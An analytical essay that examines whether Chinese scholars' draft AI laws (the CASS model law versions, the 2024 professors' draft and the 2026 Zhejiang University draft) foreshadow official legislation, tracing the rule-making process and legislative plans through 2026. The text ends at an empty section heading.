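# Reading Chinese scholars' draft AI laws as leading indicators of state policy

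## How scholars' ideas reach Chinese AI rule-makers

A scholars' draft is a complete draft law that academics write and publish. It has chapters and numbered articles like a statute, but no legal force. Chinese scholars normally supply two or three such drafts before an important law passes, according to a March 2024 report in Global Times, a state-run newspaper. The two main drafts on artificial intelligence came from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) in August 2023 and a group of law professors in March 2024. Both propose a comprehensive AI law, meaning a single national statute for AI in general. The Chinese state has not yet published a text of its own.

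Foreign analysts read scholars' drafts because officials do most of their drafting behind closed doors, whereas a scholars' draft is a full, public text by people whom officials may be consulting. But the drafts are only loosely connected to official legislation. Webster and Zhou, in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the CASS draft, noted that some scholars' drafts feed directly into legislative work and visibly influence the official text, while in other cases the process falters.

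A leading indicator is something observable that changes before the thing it helps to predict. A scholars' draft can be one only if the scholars' ideas can reach the people who write the rules.

### Statutes and departmental rules

China has regulated AI mostly through departmental rules, which ministries and regulators issue themselves. These rules rank below statutes, but they are also binding and are quicker to make. The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, passes statutes, usually through its Standing Committee. The State Council, China's cabinet, prepares many of the bills.

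The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote most of the early AI rules at this lower level, covering recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Statutes contain less on AI. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI governance. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the article creates no detailed duties but gives later AI rules a basis in statute.

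Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, reconstructs how the CAC writes rules in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). The agency has long experience of controlling online content but less expertise in the technical and legal sides of AI, so it relies on outside experts. Sheehan reports that a single regulation may involve more than a hundred of them. Some offer general ideas, others draft passages, and the regulator sometimes sets up a formal "expert drafting small group". The choice of experts depends partly on which CAC bureau is in charge, since bureau heads have their own networks. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, to other ministries, out for public comment, and back to the ministries before the final version is published.

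A national AI law would have different gatekeepers from the CAC's rules. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, named the State Council and the NPC, but expected much of the drafting and bargaining to happen within and between the ministries below them. If that is right, some lessons from the CAC's rules would apply to a statute, but not all, because none of those rules had to pass the legislature.

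### The policy funnel

In the 2023 paper Sheehan sets out a model of the whole process, which he calls the policy funnel. It has four layers.

The first layer, real-world roots, consists of the events that make a rule seem necessary, such as a new technology or a scandal, and the economic and political conditions that limit the burden a rule can impose. ChatGPT prompted the generative AI rules. The second layer, ideology, determines what counts as a problem. Sheehan uses the term for both the formal doctrine of the Chinese Communist Party and Xi Jinping's own worldview. Xi micromanages some policies, but Sheehan found no sign that he did so with the AI rules. State media had not described Xi as directing them, and they lack the hard-line character of his known interventions.

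The third layer is the "world of ideas", where scholars, think-tank analysts, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over what to do. Many policy ideas start here, though many go no further. Nobody gets far by contradicting Xi's expressed wishes, but Sheehan found the debate on AI unusually open, perhaps because the questions are technical and new, and the ministries have not had decades to settle into fixed positions on them.

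Finally, party and state bureaucracies compete with one another as they turn ideas into official text. The CAC gained an advantage in December 2020, when the party's Central Committee included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, two topics the agency had claimed, in a list of legal issues to address over the following five years.

Sheehan warns that the layers are porous and that regulations often "pinball forward and backward" through them. A scholars' draft belongs to the third layer, so even a good one must still get through the ministries.

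### Two rules traced backward

Sheehan uses what he calls reverse engineering to find out which ideas made it into China's AI rules. He breaks an adopted rule into its terms, concepts and requirements, then traces each one back to its source. His evidence includes state media archives, policy documents and conversations with people who advised on the drafting.

Article 20 of the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms requires companies whose algorithms dispatch workers to protect those workers' rights to pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set wages and schedules. This is an odd provision for a regulation about online content, and the CAC has no obvious interest in labor. Sheehan traces it to a long investigation of food delivery that the magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020. The investigation drew extensively on labor sociologists, among them Sun Ping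 of CASS, who had spent years surveying drivers. China then had 6 million delivery drivers, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, together held 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms had cut delivery times so much that drivers ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. The investigation went viral. Ele.me responded by letting customers agree to wait five more minutes, which satisfied few people, and state media joined in the criticism.

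Officials then moved in steps. On July 7, 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month seven agencies, the CAC among them, told platforms to set delivery times by a "moderate algorithm" in place of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC's public draft of the recommendation rules followed in August with the protections for workers in it, and the final version of December kept them. (Sheehan discusses Article 20 among the additions between draft and final text, but by his own timeline the August draft already had the worker provisions. What the last round did add was a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, most likely at the wish of the antitrust regulator, which co-signed.)

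The best evidence for the link is testimony from advisers who had worked on the rules, who told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry over it had prompted the provisions. But not everyone could reach the rule-makers. Sociologists did so through a magazine, while the police often detained drivers who led strikes over their treatment.

The other case is the term "deep synthesis". In February 2019 an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from an old television series, and that August a face-swapping app, Zao, became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Regulators began to worry about deepfakes. The regulation they finalized in November 2022 uses "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfake", and covers text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that an algorithm has generated or edited.

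Sheehan found that "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before May 2020. That month the in-house think tank of Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, published a report using the term. Its researchers argued that the name "deepfake" was unscientific and stigmatized a technology with many good uses, and that governments should not rush to regulate it. Seven months later the Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes", but the CAC had switched to "deep synthesis" by the time it published its draft in January 2022.

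Sheehan can't say how the word reached regulators. Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for it, or regulators may have picked it up from the policy discussions around them. It is also unclear whether Tencent benefited. Its researchers advertised everything the technology could do, which may have helped widen the rules from face swaps to all kinds of generated media, though regulators may have planned that anyway.

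Credit is even harder to assign for the generative AI rules. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that required both training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard that developers of language models could not realistically meet. The July version was much softer. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it reflected many suggestions from scholars, who had held roundtables and published specific amendments, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly for similar changes. Sheehan, interviewed in Colville's *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), attributed the softening to other parts of the bureaucracy, which were concerned about the economy and competition with the United States. These accounts are compatible, but an analyst can't tell from the final text how much the scholars influenced it.

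### What Carnegie claims

Sheehan said in 2023 that he aimed to move analysis further up the policy "supply chain" by looking for early signals of coming policy. He listed academia, the media, think tanks, companies, and the party and state bureaucracies as places to look. His list does not include complete draft laws by scholars, and it could not have included the two main AI drafts because his paper came out a month before the first of them.

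In the 2024 interview, Colville pointed out that an AI law had existed in unofficial draft since August 2023, and asked Sheehan whether the leadership was still pursuing one. Sheehan answered that this was unclear, that policymakers often favored a "small, fast, flexible" approach, and that the text of a law was most likely at least two years away. He drew no inference from the draft's contents. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 paper also covers the delay to a comprehensive law without using the scholars' texts as evidence. Sheehan and his colleagues don't claim in either place that a scholars' draft predicts the law.

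Analysts have, however, applied the approach to other early signs. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, said one "indicator to watch" was whether China would create or strengthen institutions that work on the safety of the most advanced AI. About six months later, a group of prominent experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, used dozens of interviews to trace the association's origins and assess what it signaled about policy. They describe academics as often the "main conduits for policy ideas" in China, but draw only modest conclusions from the association's launch. In their account, it represented China abroad and did not test models at home, and the government probably backed it mainly to take part in international discussions.

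In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) examined who was behind the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding roadmap that two bodies under the CAC released in September 2025. It had more on open-source models, jobs, weapons and loss of human control than the first version, released a year earlier. Sheehan and Singer judged that it was written mainly for domestic readers, and thought it "could also preview" technical standards and possibly regulations.

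They had a track record to judge by. Four months after the first version, one of the two bodies published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after the second, it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The scholars' drafts of an AI law had no comparable record, and no regulator released them.

### What backward tracing misses

An analyst who studies only adopted rules sees only the proposals that succeeded. Suppose scholars make 200 proposals and regulators adopt ten. Working backward from the rules, the analyst traces ten provisions to scholars. The analyst would find the same ten if scholars had made only 20 proposals, but the chance of any one proposal being adopted would have been 50 percent instead of 5. Working backward can show that scholars' ideas reach regulators, but a forecaster also needs to know what share of proposals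 regulators adopt, which requires starting from all the proposals, including those that failed.

It is easy to find scholars' proposals that failed. In the early 2000s a government office asked a team of experts to work on a personal information protection law, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. Webster and Zhou recount that by the time officials resumed work, technology and law had changed so much that little of the 2005 text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. Someone tracing the 2021 law back to its origins could easily overlook the earlier draft. In the same collection, Mingli Shi recalls that respected scholars, including the CASS professor Zhou Hanhua, had argued for a new agency to protect personal data. The law instead gave the coordinating role to the CAC, and supervision remains split among several regulators.

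Tracing a rule's origins can also turn up more than one possible source. The recommendation rules created a registry in which companies must file information about their algorithms. Sheehan found that a Chinese legal scholar, Liu Deliang, had called for one in 2016. He also learned that an expert had pointed the CAC to New York City's directory of the algorithms that city agencies use. Either or both could have inspired the registry.

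Sheehan doesn't address the selection problem directly, but he concedes much of it. He calls the funnel a conceptual framework, describes the events behind each rule as unique and the process as often ad hoc, and writes that public debates "do not fully dictate policy". He argues that there is often a pattern all the same, and that it helps to know who is involved. Sheehan and Singer call the explainers that Chinese experts publish on official documents useful but "not a perfect proxy" for future regulation. This caution is fair. The advisers' testimony makes the delivery-worker case much stronger than a resemblance between two texts would, but it is still unknown how often scholars' ideas make it into rules.

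Both main cases are also narrow, one involving a single article and the other a single term. A scholars' draft proposes dozens of articles, and officials may adopt one without the others.

### Questions to ask of a draft

Without a hit rate, an analyst has to judge each draft by how it came about. Who wrote it matters because officials go back to experts they know. The authors' official roles matter more, and the word "scholar" can hide them. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the drafters of the CASS text's second version included government advisers on AI legislation. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists Hong Yanqing, the professor whose explainer of the governance framework Sheehan and Singer quoted, among the third version's authors.

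Officials also contribute to the scholarly debate. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported that Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, set out his views on AI legislation in a 2026 journal article. Wang's post puts him closer to the drafting of any future bill than most professors are.

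A government office's request for a draft is evidence that officials were interested at the time, though the 2005 draft was also requested and led to little. Labels are a poor guide to whether a draft is official. In the English translation of the 2024 draft, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, an introductory note calls the text "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which a hurried reader could take for the state's own, but the Chinese subtitle describes it as a draft of scholars' suggestions. Authors also have reasons to promote their drafts. Zhang Linghan, one of the leading drafters of the 2024 text, told Global Times that it provides directions for future legislation.

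Last, an analyst should check what changed between versions and when, since the dates matter as much as the content. Ding's *Expert Draft AI Law Changelog* tracks the CASS text from version 1.0 through 1.1 to 2.0. If the scholars add a provision after officials have announced it, the draft is following policy, and a forecaster learns nothing new from the addition.

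## What the main drafts propose and who wrote them

The CASS team published version 1.0 of its model law, which has 73 articles, in mid-August 2023. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, provides the full text in English and Chinese in its *Translation* (2023). Much of the draft consists of general principles, such as fairness and transparency, and promises of state support for computing power, data and training. Its most distinctive proposal is a permit system under a new national regulator.

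### The CASS negative list

Article 23 requires a permit for AI products and services on a "negative list", while providers only have to register the rest. A company could develop or sell a listed product once it had a permit, although the name suggests a list of bans and Johanna Costigan, a contributor to Webster and Zhou's 2023 forum, described it that way.

The national AI regulator would take the lead in writing and updating the list. It would consider how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with or illegally used it. Article 73 requires the regulator to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect.

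Companies would need the permit before they started research and development, not just before release (Article 24). An applicant must be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, and must have an ethics review system, an emergency plan and specialist staff (Article 25). The regulator has 10 working days to check the paperwork and 45 days to decide, with a possible 10-day extension, and it must explain a refusal (Article 27). If a technical improvement or a new group of users changes the risks, the company has to apply again (Article 29). Developers update their models often, so they might have to apply many times, depending on what the regulator counted as a change in risk.

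A company that works without a permit could lose up to 4 percent of its previous year's revenue under Article 63. (That article cites the wrong provision for the offense, Article 32, which is about answering questions from the public. Version 1.0 was an early draft in more than name.)

Registration is much less demanding. Within ten working days of launch, a provider submits its contact details, the types of algorithm it uses and its own safety assessment (Article 44). If the file is complete, the authorities issue a registration number within 30 working days (Article 45).

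The system's strictness depends on the list, which the draft does not include. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the Beijing AI safety group that organized the translation, pointed out in the forum that the drafters had not specified how regulators would draw up the list or how it would relate to the science ministry's existing ethics reviews. Mingli Shi added that a long or vague list could hold back the technology, which the drafters had hoped to avoid. The missing list also makes forecasting harder, because Article 23 would allow a list containing only power-grid control or one containing every large language model.

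### A new regulator

Article 12 puts a National AI Office in charge of developing and managing AI. Under Article 51, the national regulator writes rules, organizes standards, monitors risks and investigates violations. Shi said the aim was to avoid "nine dragons governing the water," a Chinese saying about too many agencies claiming authority over the same thing.

She doubted that creating an office would be enough. It would need explicit powers to investigate and enforce, and the law would also have to limit the powers of existing agencies. Article 12 instead tells other departments, including military ones, to cooperate according to their own responsibilities. Qiheng Chen, another contributor, noted that existing regulators already handle some of the issues AI raises, such as competition and privacy, so someone would first have to work out which harms are new.

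### Foundation models and human control

Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The CASS text does not define them, but Article 43 gives their developers six duties:

- manage security risks
- manage the model and its data properly
- set fair rules for those who build on the model, without abusing a dominant market position
- help those companies meet their own obligations
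- cut off any that seriously break the law
- set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development, and publish a social responsibility report every year

Jason Zhou saw these duties, together with the provisions on human control, as evidence that Chinese and international experts were converging on concerns about the most advanced AI. There is some reason for caution about this reading, because the duties to set fair rules, cut off violators, appoint outside supervisors and publish a report closely follow Article 58 of the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, which applies to large internet platforms. Article 43 treats foundation model developers much as Chinese law already treated app store owners, and it has no tests for dangerous capabilities and no threshold at which a model becomes too risky to release.

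The human control provisions are more specific, but their detailed requirements cover only listed products. Other products are subject only to the general principle in Article 4 that humans should always be able to supervise and control AI. Article 25 turns part of that principle into a condition for a permit, since applicants need staff trained in human supervision and "safe and controllable" technical safeguards. Article 50 requires providers of listed products to ensure that people can step in and take over at any time while the system is running by itself.

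### Versions 1.1 to 3.0

Version 1.1 followed on September 7, 2023, only about three weeks after version 1.0, and was probably a light revision. The law firm Akin, in *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), summarized it as specifying safety issues and the division of responsibilities, which were already the main subjects of the earlier version.

Version 2.0, of April 16, 2024, changed more. Chen had complained in the forum that the first text had no separate provision for open-source models, whose developers may be researchers who can't afford continuing compliance. Article 16 of version 1.0 had encouraged open-source communities but not reduced anyone's duties. According to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), version 2.0 added detail on open source, including guidelines for companies, and provisions on training data and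 protecting AI-generated output. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, list other additions: an ethics committee of experts, duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for companies that invest in AI safety.

Zhou and colleagues issued the latest version, 3.0, in June 2025. It keeps the negative list and adds a "safe harbor", which limits the liability of generative AI providers under certain conditions. It also includes incentives for open source, support for small companies and protection for whistleblowers. Two months earlier, MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) described an updated academic proposal that recommended clearer fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models. That proposal was probably an earlier release of the same text.

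### The 2024 scholars' draft

Seven authors wrote the competing text. Six are law professors or associate professors at different universities, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Their draft has 96 articles in nine chapters. Besides the expected chapters on development, obligations, supervision and liability, it has one on users' rights and another on particular uses, such as medicine, courts and self-driving cars.

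Zhang and Yang's draft has no negative list, and companies need a license only where another law or administrative regulation requires one (Article 49). The draft instead singles out "critical AI", which Article 50 defines as AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impon people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. The draft doesn't specify that level in numbers, and it allows other laws to add categories.

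The state identifies which systems are critical (Article 62). Once notified, a provider has seven working days to register (Article 53). It must also appoint a named person responsible for AI protection, assess security risks at least once a year, disclose the risks it finds and prepare for emergencies (Articles 52 to 56). So a company could develop and launch a powerful model without asking permission, and take on the heavier duties only after officials had designated it.

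The draft leaves supervision to existing State Council departments, each in its own field, under a national coordination mechanism (Articles 58 and 59), and does not create an AI office.

Its liability rules are more detailed than those in version 1.0 of the CASS text. When an ordinary AI system injures someone, the provider is liable if it failed to meet its obligations under the law. The provider of a critical AI system is liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault (Article 85). A user who is at fault is also liable, and a developer or provider that neglected its duties bears a corresponding share of liability (Article 86). If a user infringes someone's rights with an AI service, the victim can notify the provider, which must act promptly or share liability for the further damage (Article 87). If a company builds a product on someone else's foundation model and breaks the law with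 it, the company is liable for the harm. The foundation model's provider is also liable only if it knew or should have known about the violation and did nothing, and it is exempt if the model is open source (Article 90).

On copyright, Article 24 lets developers train models on other people's works without permission or payment if the use differs from the work's original purpose, does not interfere with its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers must mark the source conspicuously. The authors don't explain how developers would do this for a model trained on billions of web pages.

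Article 36 allows copyright or patent protection for material made with AI if it meets the conditions of existing law, taking into account how much the user contributed. The user owns the rights unless the parties agree otherwise, and the owner must be a person or a legal entity, not the AI. This partly restates a November 2023 decision in which the Beijing Internet Court recognized copyright in an AI-generated image because the user had exercised enough creative control. But according to Legal 500, courts in Suzhou and Shanghai rejected similar claims where they found too little human input.

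Article 77 covers "general AI", which the draft defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in many fields. Developers must use "value alignment" and other techniques to make it safe, assess its safety regularly and report the results. This addresses advanced AI more directly than anything in version 1.0 of the CASS text. But Article 95 excludes scientific research and free and open-source AI from the whole law. Read literally, that exclusion would let a developer avoid both Article 77 and the rules on critical AI by releasing its model free of charge as open source, however capable the model was.

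| | CASS model law, version 1.0 | 2024 scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | For everything on the negative list, including research and development (Arts. 23–24) | Only where other laws require them; critical AI registers after designation (Arts. 49, 53) |
| Regulator | New National AI Office (Art. 12) | Existing departments plus a coordination mechanism (Arts. 58–59) |
| Liability | Developers and providers that breach their duties must disprove fault (Art. 66) | Only providers of critical AI must disprove fault; users at fault also pay (Arts. 85–86) |
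| Training data | Measures against bias, no copyright exception (Art. 37) | Unpaid use of copyrighted works under conditions (Art. 24) |
| Open source | State encouragement, no lighter duties (Art. 16) | Outside the law if free (Art. 95) |
| Frontier risk | Outside supervisors for foundation models; human takeover of listed AI (Arts. 43, 50) | Extra duties for large foundation models; alignment and safety assessments for general AI (Arts. 50, 77) |

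### When agreement between the drafts is informative

If two rival teams independently reach the same conclusion, an official drafter might well reach it too, but the teams may also agree because they copied the same source. Both drafts fine a company up to 1 million yuan for refusing to correct a violation. For serious cases, both set a maximum of 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or a share of annual revenue, which is 4 percent in the CASS text and 5 percent in the other. The amounts come from Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which also has the 5 percent, so the similarity may not reflect a consensus on how harshly to punish AI companies.

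The drafts borrow many provisions from existing law. Both teams grade AI by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it could do, in nearly the same words that the 2021 Data Security Law uses to grade data. The 2024 draft's duties for critical AI closely track the 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure, including the requirement to report a merger or dissolution. An official law would probably contain similar provisions, but readers could predict that from the existing statutes alone.

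Other provisions resemble the European Union's AI Act, a comprehensive law that the EU was still considering while the CASS team was writing. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer who contributed to the forum, pointed out that both texts divide companies into developers, providers and users. The CASS requirements for technical documentation, quality management, automatic logs and human intervention match the EU's main requirements for high-risk systems. So the takeover clause in Article 50 may reflect the influence of the EU law more than any Chinese government worry about losing control of AI.

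Cheng told Global Times that the 2024 draft differed from the EU's approach because it regulated only key AI, banned no applications outright and covered the use of data and intellectual property, which she said the EU act did not. She overstated the last point, since the EU act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy. But she was right that the draft is lighter overall. Both exempt open-source systems, but the EU's exemption excludes those it classes as high-risk, while the draft's Article 95 makes no such exception.

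Agreement between drafts is more informative when it can't come from copying, and the best example is the change in the CASS text. Version 1.0 had no copyright exception for training and no relief for open source. By 2025 its drafters had moved toward the 2024 team's position on both and added a safe harbor for generative AI. Neither existing Chinese statutes nor the EU act required these changes. They suggest that academic opinion was shifting toward fewer burdens on developers, and a forecaster could reasonably expect officials to have heard the same arguments.

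The teams were not fully independent, however. Six of the seven scholars who wrote the 2024 draft joined Zhou Hui that year in a symposium in the journal *人工智能法* on whether an AI law was necessary and feasible (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The editors wrote that the drafts had helped make legislation the mainstream view among scholars, but that its aims, structure and specific rules remained in serious dispute. The comparison by Wang and colleagues, which contrasts a centralized CASS model with a more flexible rival, is also an insider's view, because all five of its authors' names appear among the 30 drafters of version 3.0.

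The teams disagree on whether to require permits and whether to create a new regulator. These are also the questions on which ministries have the most to gain or lose. Someone who read only the CASS text in 2023 could easily have expected a permit system and a National AI Office, but the next group of experts to publish a draft wanted neither.

### Advisers and official drafters

Zhou Hui was deputy director of the CASS office for cyber and information law when version 1.0 appeared, and chaired a research project on AI ethics and regulation. In January 2026, China Daily identified him as an associate research fellow at the CASS Institute of Law. CASS is a state institution, but these are research posts. There is more evidence of advisory work by the government advisers among his co-drafters than by Zhou.

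His team's explanatory note presented version 1.0 as a reference for legislative work and promised a second version. The team also had readers abroad in mind for *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024). The aims listed in its summary include contributing to the global debate and offering a roadmap for compliance, and the organizers planned translations into English, French and Spanish.

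Zhang Linghan's best-known advisory role was as one of two Chinese members of the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which gave her standing but no part in writing Chinese law. In China, she has actively contributed to consultations on AI regulation, according to *Professor Zhang Linghan*, a Geopolitechs newsletter post by a self-described close friend. Global Times reported that all the scholars on her team had taken part in legislative work of some kind. She told the newspaper that their draft was meant to prevent security risks, guide the industry and show the world China's thinking on AI governance.

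All this makes it likely that both teams had contact with officials. It does not show that officials told them what to write, and no public evidence shows that a government body commissioned either draft. This matters a lot to a forecaster because a commissioned draft reflects at least some choices of the office that ordered it. An adviser's own draft may reflect what officials are thinking, but it may equally contain ideas that officials have rejected and the adviser is now taking to the public. Cheng's employer makes the 2024 draft look closest to a ministry, and its plan to leave existing departments in charge would suit the industry ministry well. These are reasons to watch the ministry's position, but they do not prove that the ministry was behind the draft.

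### The Zhejiang University draft

In October 2026 Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes released another complete draft, version 1.0. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduced it with three practical questions: whether an AI company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is responsible for a language model's mistakes, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can collect evidence and defend their rights.

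Scholars interviewed by Caixin said the draft included specific provisions to protect users and also responded to companies' complaints about duplicate requirements, too many procedures to complete in advance, and too heavy a burden on small and medium-sized firms. Dorwart had warned in 2023 that a new AI law could add to the filings and security assessments companies already faced. By 2026 the CAC and other regulators had issued several more sets of AI rules without waiting for a comprehensive law, so the Zhejiang team was proposing a statute partly to tidy up the existing rules.

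## Whether the drafts signalled when a law would come

The State Council was already planning an AI law when the CASS team published version 1.0 of its draft in August 2023. About ten weeks earlier the cabinet had put one in its legislative plan, the yearly list of bills it intends to work on. (Webster and Zhou date the announcement to May, but the State Council (2023) gives June 6 as the day of release. The cabinet signs its plans some days before it publishes them, which may explain the difference.)

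Many readers thought a bill was imminent. *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (Global Times, 2023) reported that the State Council would submit a draft to the NPC Standing Committee that year. In *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, Feng (2023) also expected the committee to review one. TechNode (2023), a technology news site, was more cautious, noting that the legislative plan set no timeline. In *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), the law firm Akin made the same prediction for 2024. No bill arrived in either year.

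### What a listing commits officials to

These forecasts did not account for the difference between the State Council's two lists of bills. The annex to its 2023 legislative plan, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), first lists 17 bills that the State Council intended to submit and names the ministries or agencies drafting each one. It then lists 34 bills, including the AI law, that the State Council would only "prepare to submit", and gives no drafters or dates for them.

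Bills on the preparatory list often advance, but slowly. Two years later, ten of the 34 were on the firm list in the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), and 13 were still in preparation. The other 11 were on neither list. Some of those, such as the accounting and statistics amendments, had already gone to the legislature, but the AI law had not. Even bills on the firm list can be delayed, as a social assistance law was on it in both 2023 and 2025.

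The NPC Standing Committee also makes its own plan, which schedules the bills it will review. It released the 2023 plan eight days before the State Council released its own. According to *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) by NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature, the plan had 25 "backup projects", none of them an AI law. NPC Observer describes backup projects as bills that will most likely pass eventually but are unlikely to come up that year. Anyone who read both plans in June 2023 had good reason to doubt that lawmakers would see an AI bill by December.

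In September 2023, three weeks after the CASS draft, the Standing Committee published a legislative plan for its term, which ends in 2028. NPC Observer (2023) translated it in full. Category I has 79 bills that the committee considers relatively ripe and plans to take up during the term. Category II has 51 bills that will follow when conditions allow, and Category III lists subjects that need more research. None of the 130 titled bills is an AI law. The plan mentions the "healthy development of artificial intelligence" only in a catch-all clause, among subjects on which the committee may schedule legislation "at the appropriate time" to carry out Party decisions.

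The five-year plan is not binding, but a place in Category I is a good sign that a bill will be completed. By late May 2026 the legislature had completed 58 of the 79 Category I bills, or 73 percent, according to an official at a press conference covered in GMT8 Press' *The 2026 legislative work plan* (2026).

### From a named bill to "comprehensive legislation"

The AI law did not advance in 2024. The State Council published a plan with 21 firm bills on May 9, as it announced in *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024), but Geopolitechs (2024) reported that the AI law was again only in the preparatory group. The Standing Committee's plan, released a day earlier, had 39 bills for review and 23 backups, but according to NPC Observer (2024), it included AI only as a subject for research.

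In 2025 the State Council dropped the AI law from both lists. The only remaining mention was a sentence about advancing legislative work on AI's healthy development, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture. The Standing Committee may have moved slightly closer to a law. BABL AI's *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, a company blog post, describes AI legislation as a preliminary review project in the committee's 2025 plan. But in its work report that March, according to China Daily, the committee had promised only to intensify research on the subject.

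The work report of March 2026 was hardly more definite. According to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026), the committee would "strengthen research" on AI legislation, but would "advance the formulation" of a law on Antarctic activities and make one on cross-border corruption. Xinhua's *Minister* (2026) reports that on March 12 Justice Minister He Rong, whose ministry coordinates the drafting of laws, similarly promised to accelerate research on AI legislation but to introduce airspace regulations that year.

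The State Council and the Standing Committee both published their 2026 plans on May 11. The State Council wanted to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates it. It probably meant a general statute, because it treated laws on data, computing power and particular uses of AI as separate work. Yet no AI law was among its 14 firm bills or the 28 in preparation. The Standing Committee asked the bodies concerned to press ahead with research and drafting, and would schedule a review as circumstances allowed. The wording was stronger than in 2025, but the listing was still weaker than in 2023, when the State Council had named a bill.

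On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation but gave no date. Caixin reported the statement the next day and added that the country still had no unified national AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that the Standing Committee session that closed on November 6 passed the Antarctic and cross-border corruption laws. The session's only AI item was the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The state had still not published a draft AI law.

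### Whether the scholars led or followed

| Date | Official step | Scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council lists an AI law for preparation | |
| August 2023 | | CASS version 1.0 |
| September 2023 | Five-year plan mentions AI but no AI law | |
| March 2024 | | 2024 scholars' draft |
| April 2024 | | CASS version 2.0 |
| May 2024 | State Council lists the law for preparation again | |
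| May 2025 | State Council drops the law | |
| June 2025 | | CASS version 3.0 |
| May 2026 | State Council calls for "comprehensive legislation" | |
| October 2026 | | Zhejiang University version 1.0 |

All of these drafts came out after the State Council first announced an AI law, so none gave advance notice that the subject was on the agenda. The CASS team may have started before the announcement, since its draft is long and came out only ten weeks later. DigiChina's translation credits the draft to a research group in a CASS project on AI ethics review, and the group had probably been studying the field for some time. But studying ethics review is different from drafting a statute, and there is no public record of when the team wrote its first articles. Even if it started early, forecasters could not have used a draft that nobody outside the team had seen.

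Some people publicly asked for an AI law before June 2023. At the NPC's annual session that March, a group of delegates led by Fang Lan submitted a bill proposing one. Officials replied that State Council agencies were doing preliminary research, especially on privacy and liability, and that the law might enter an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe", according to the January 2024 issue of NPC Observer's newsletter (Changhao, 2024).

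That bill came before the listing, but delegate bills are also a poor signal. Delegates submitted 271 in 2023, and Changhao notes that the NPC has not directly acted on one in decades. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) reports that delegates were still proposing an AI law in June 2025, when the official newspaper Legal Daily put their proposals on its front page. In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, Changhao found no meaningful news of the law in the NPC committees' reports at the end of that year.

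The later drafts were no better guides to the official timetable. The 2024 scholars' draft preceded the second listing by two months, but that listing only repeated the first. The CASS team released version 2.0 on April 16, 2024, the same day the Standing Committee finalized a plan that treated AI as a research topic. Version 3.0 came out about a month after the State Council dropped the law. A forecaster who took each new draft as a sign of momentum would have grown more confident as the law's official prospects worsened.

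The Zhejiang draft appeared five months after the State Council called for comprehensive legislation. Its drafters may have expected officials to need a text soon. That was a reasonable guess, but anyone could have made it from the May plans.

### Explanations for the delay

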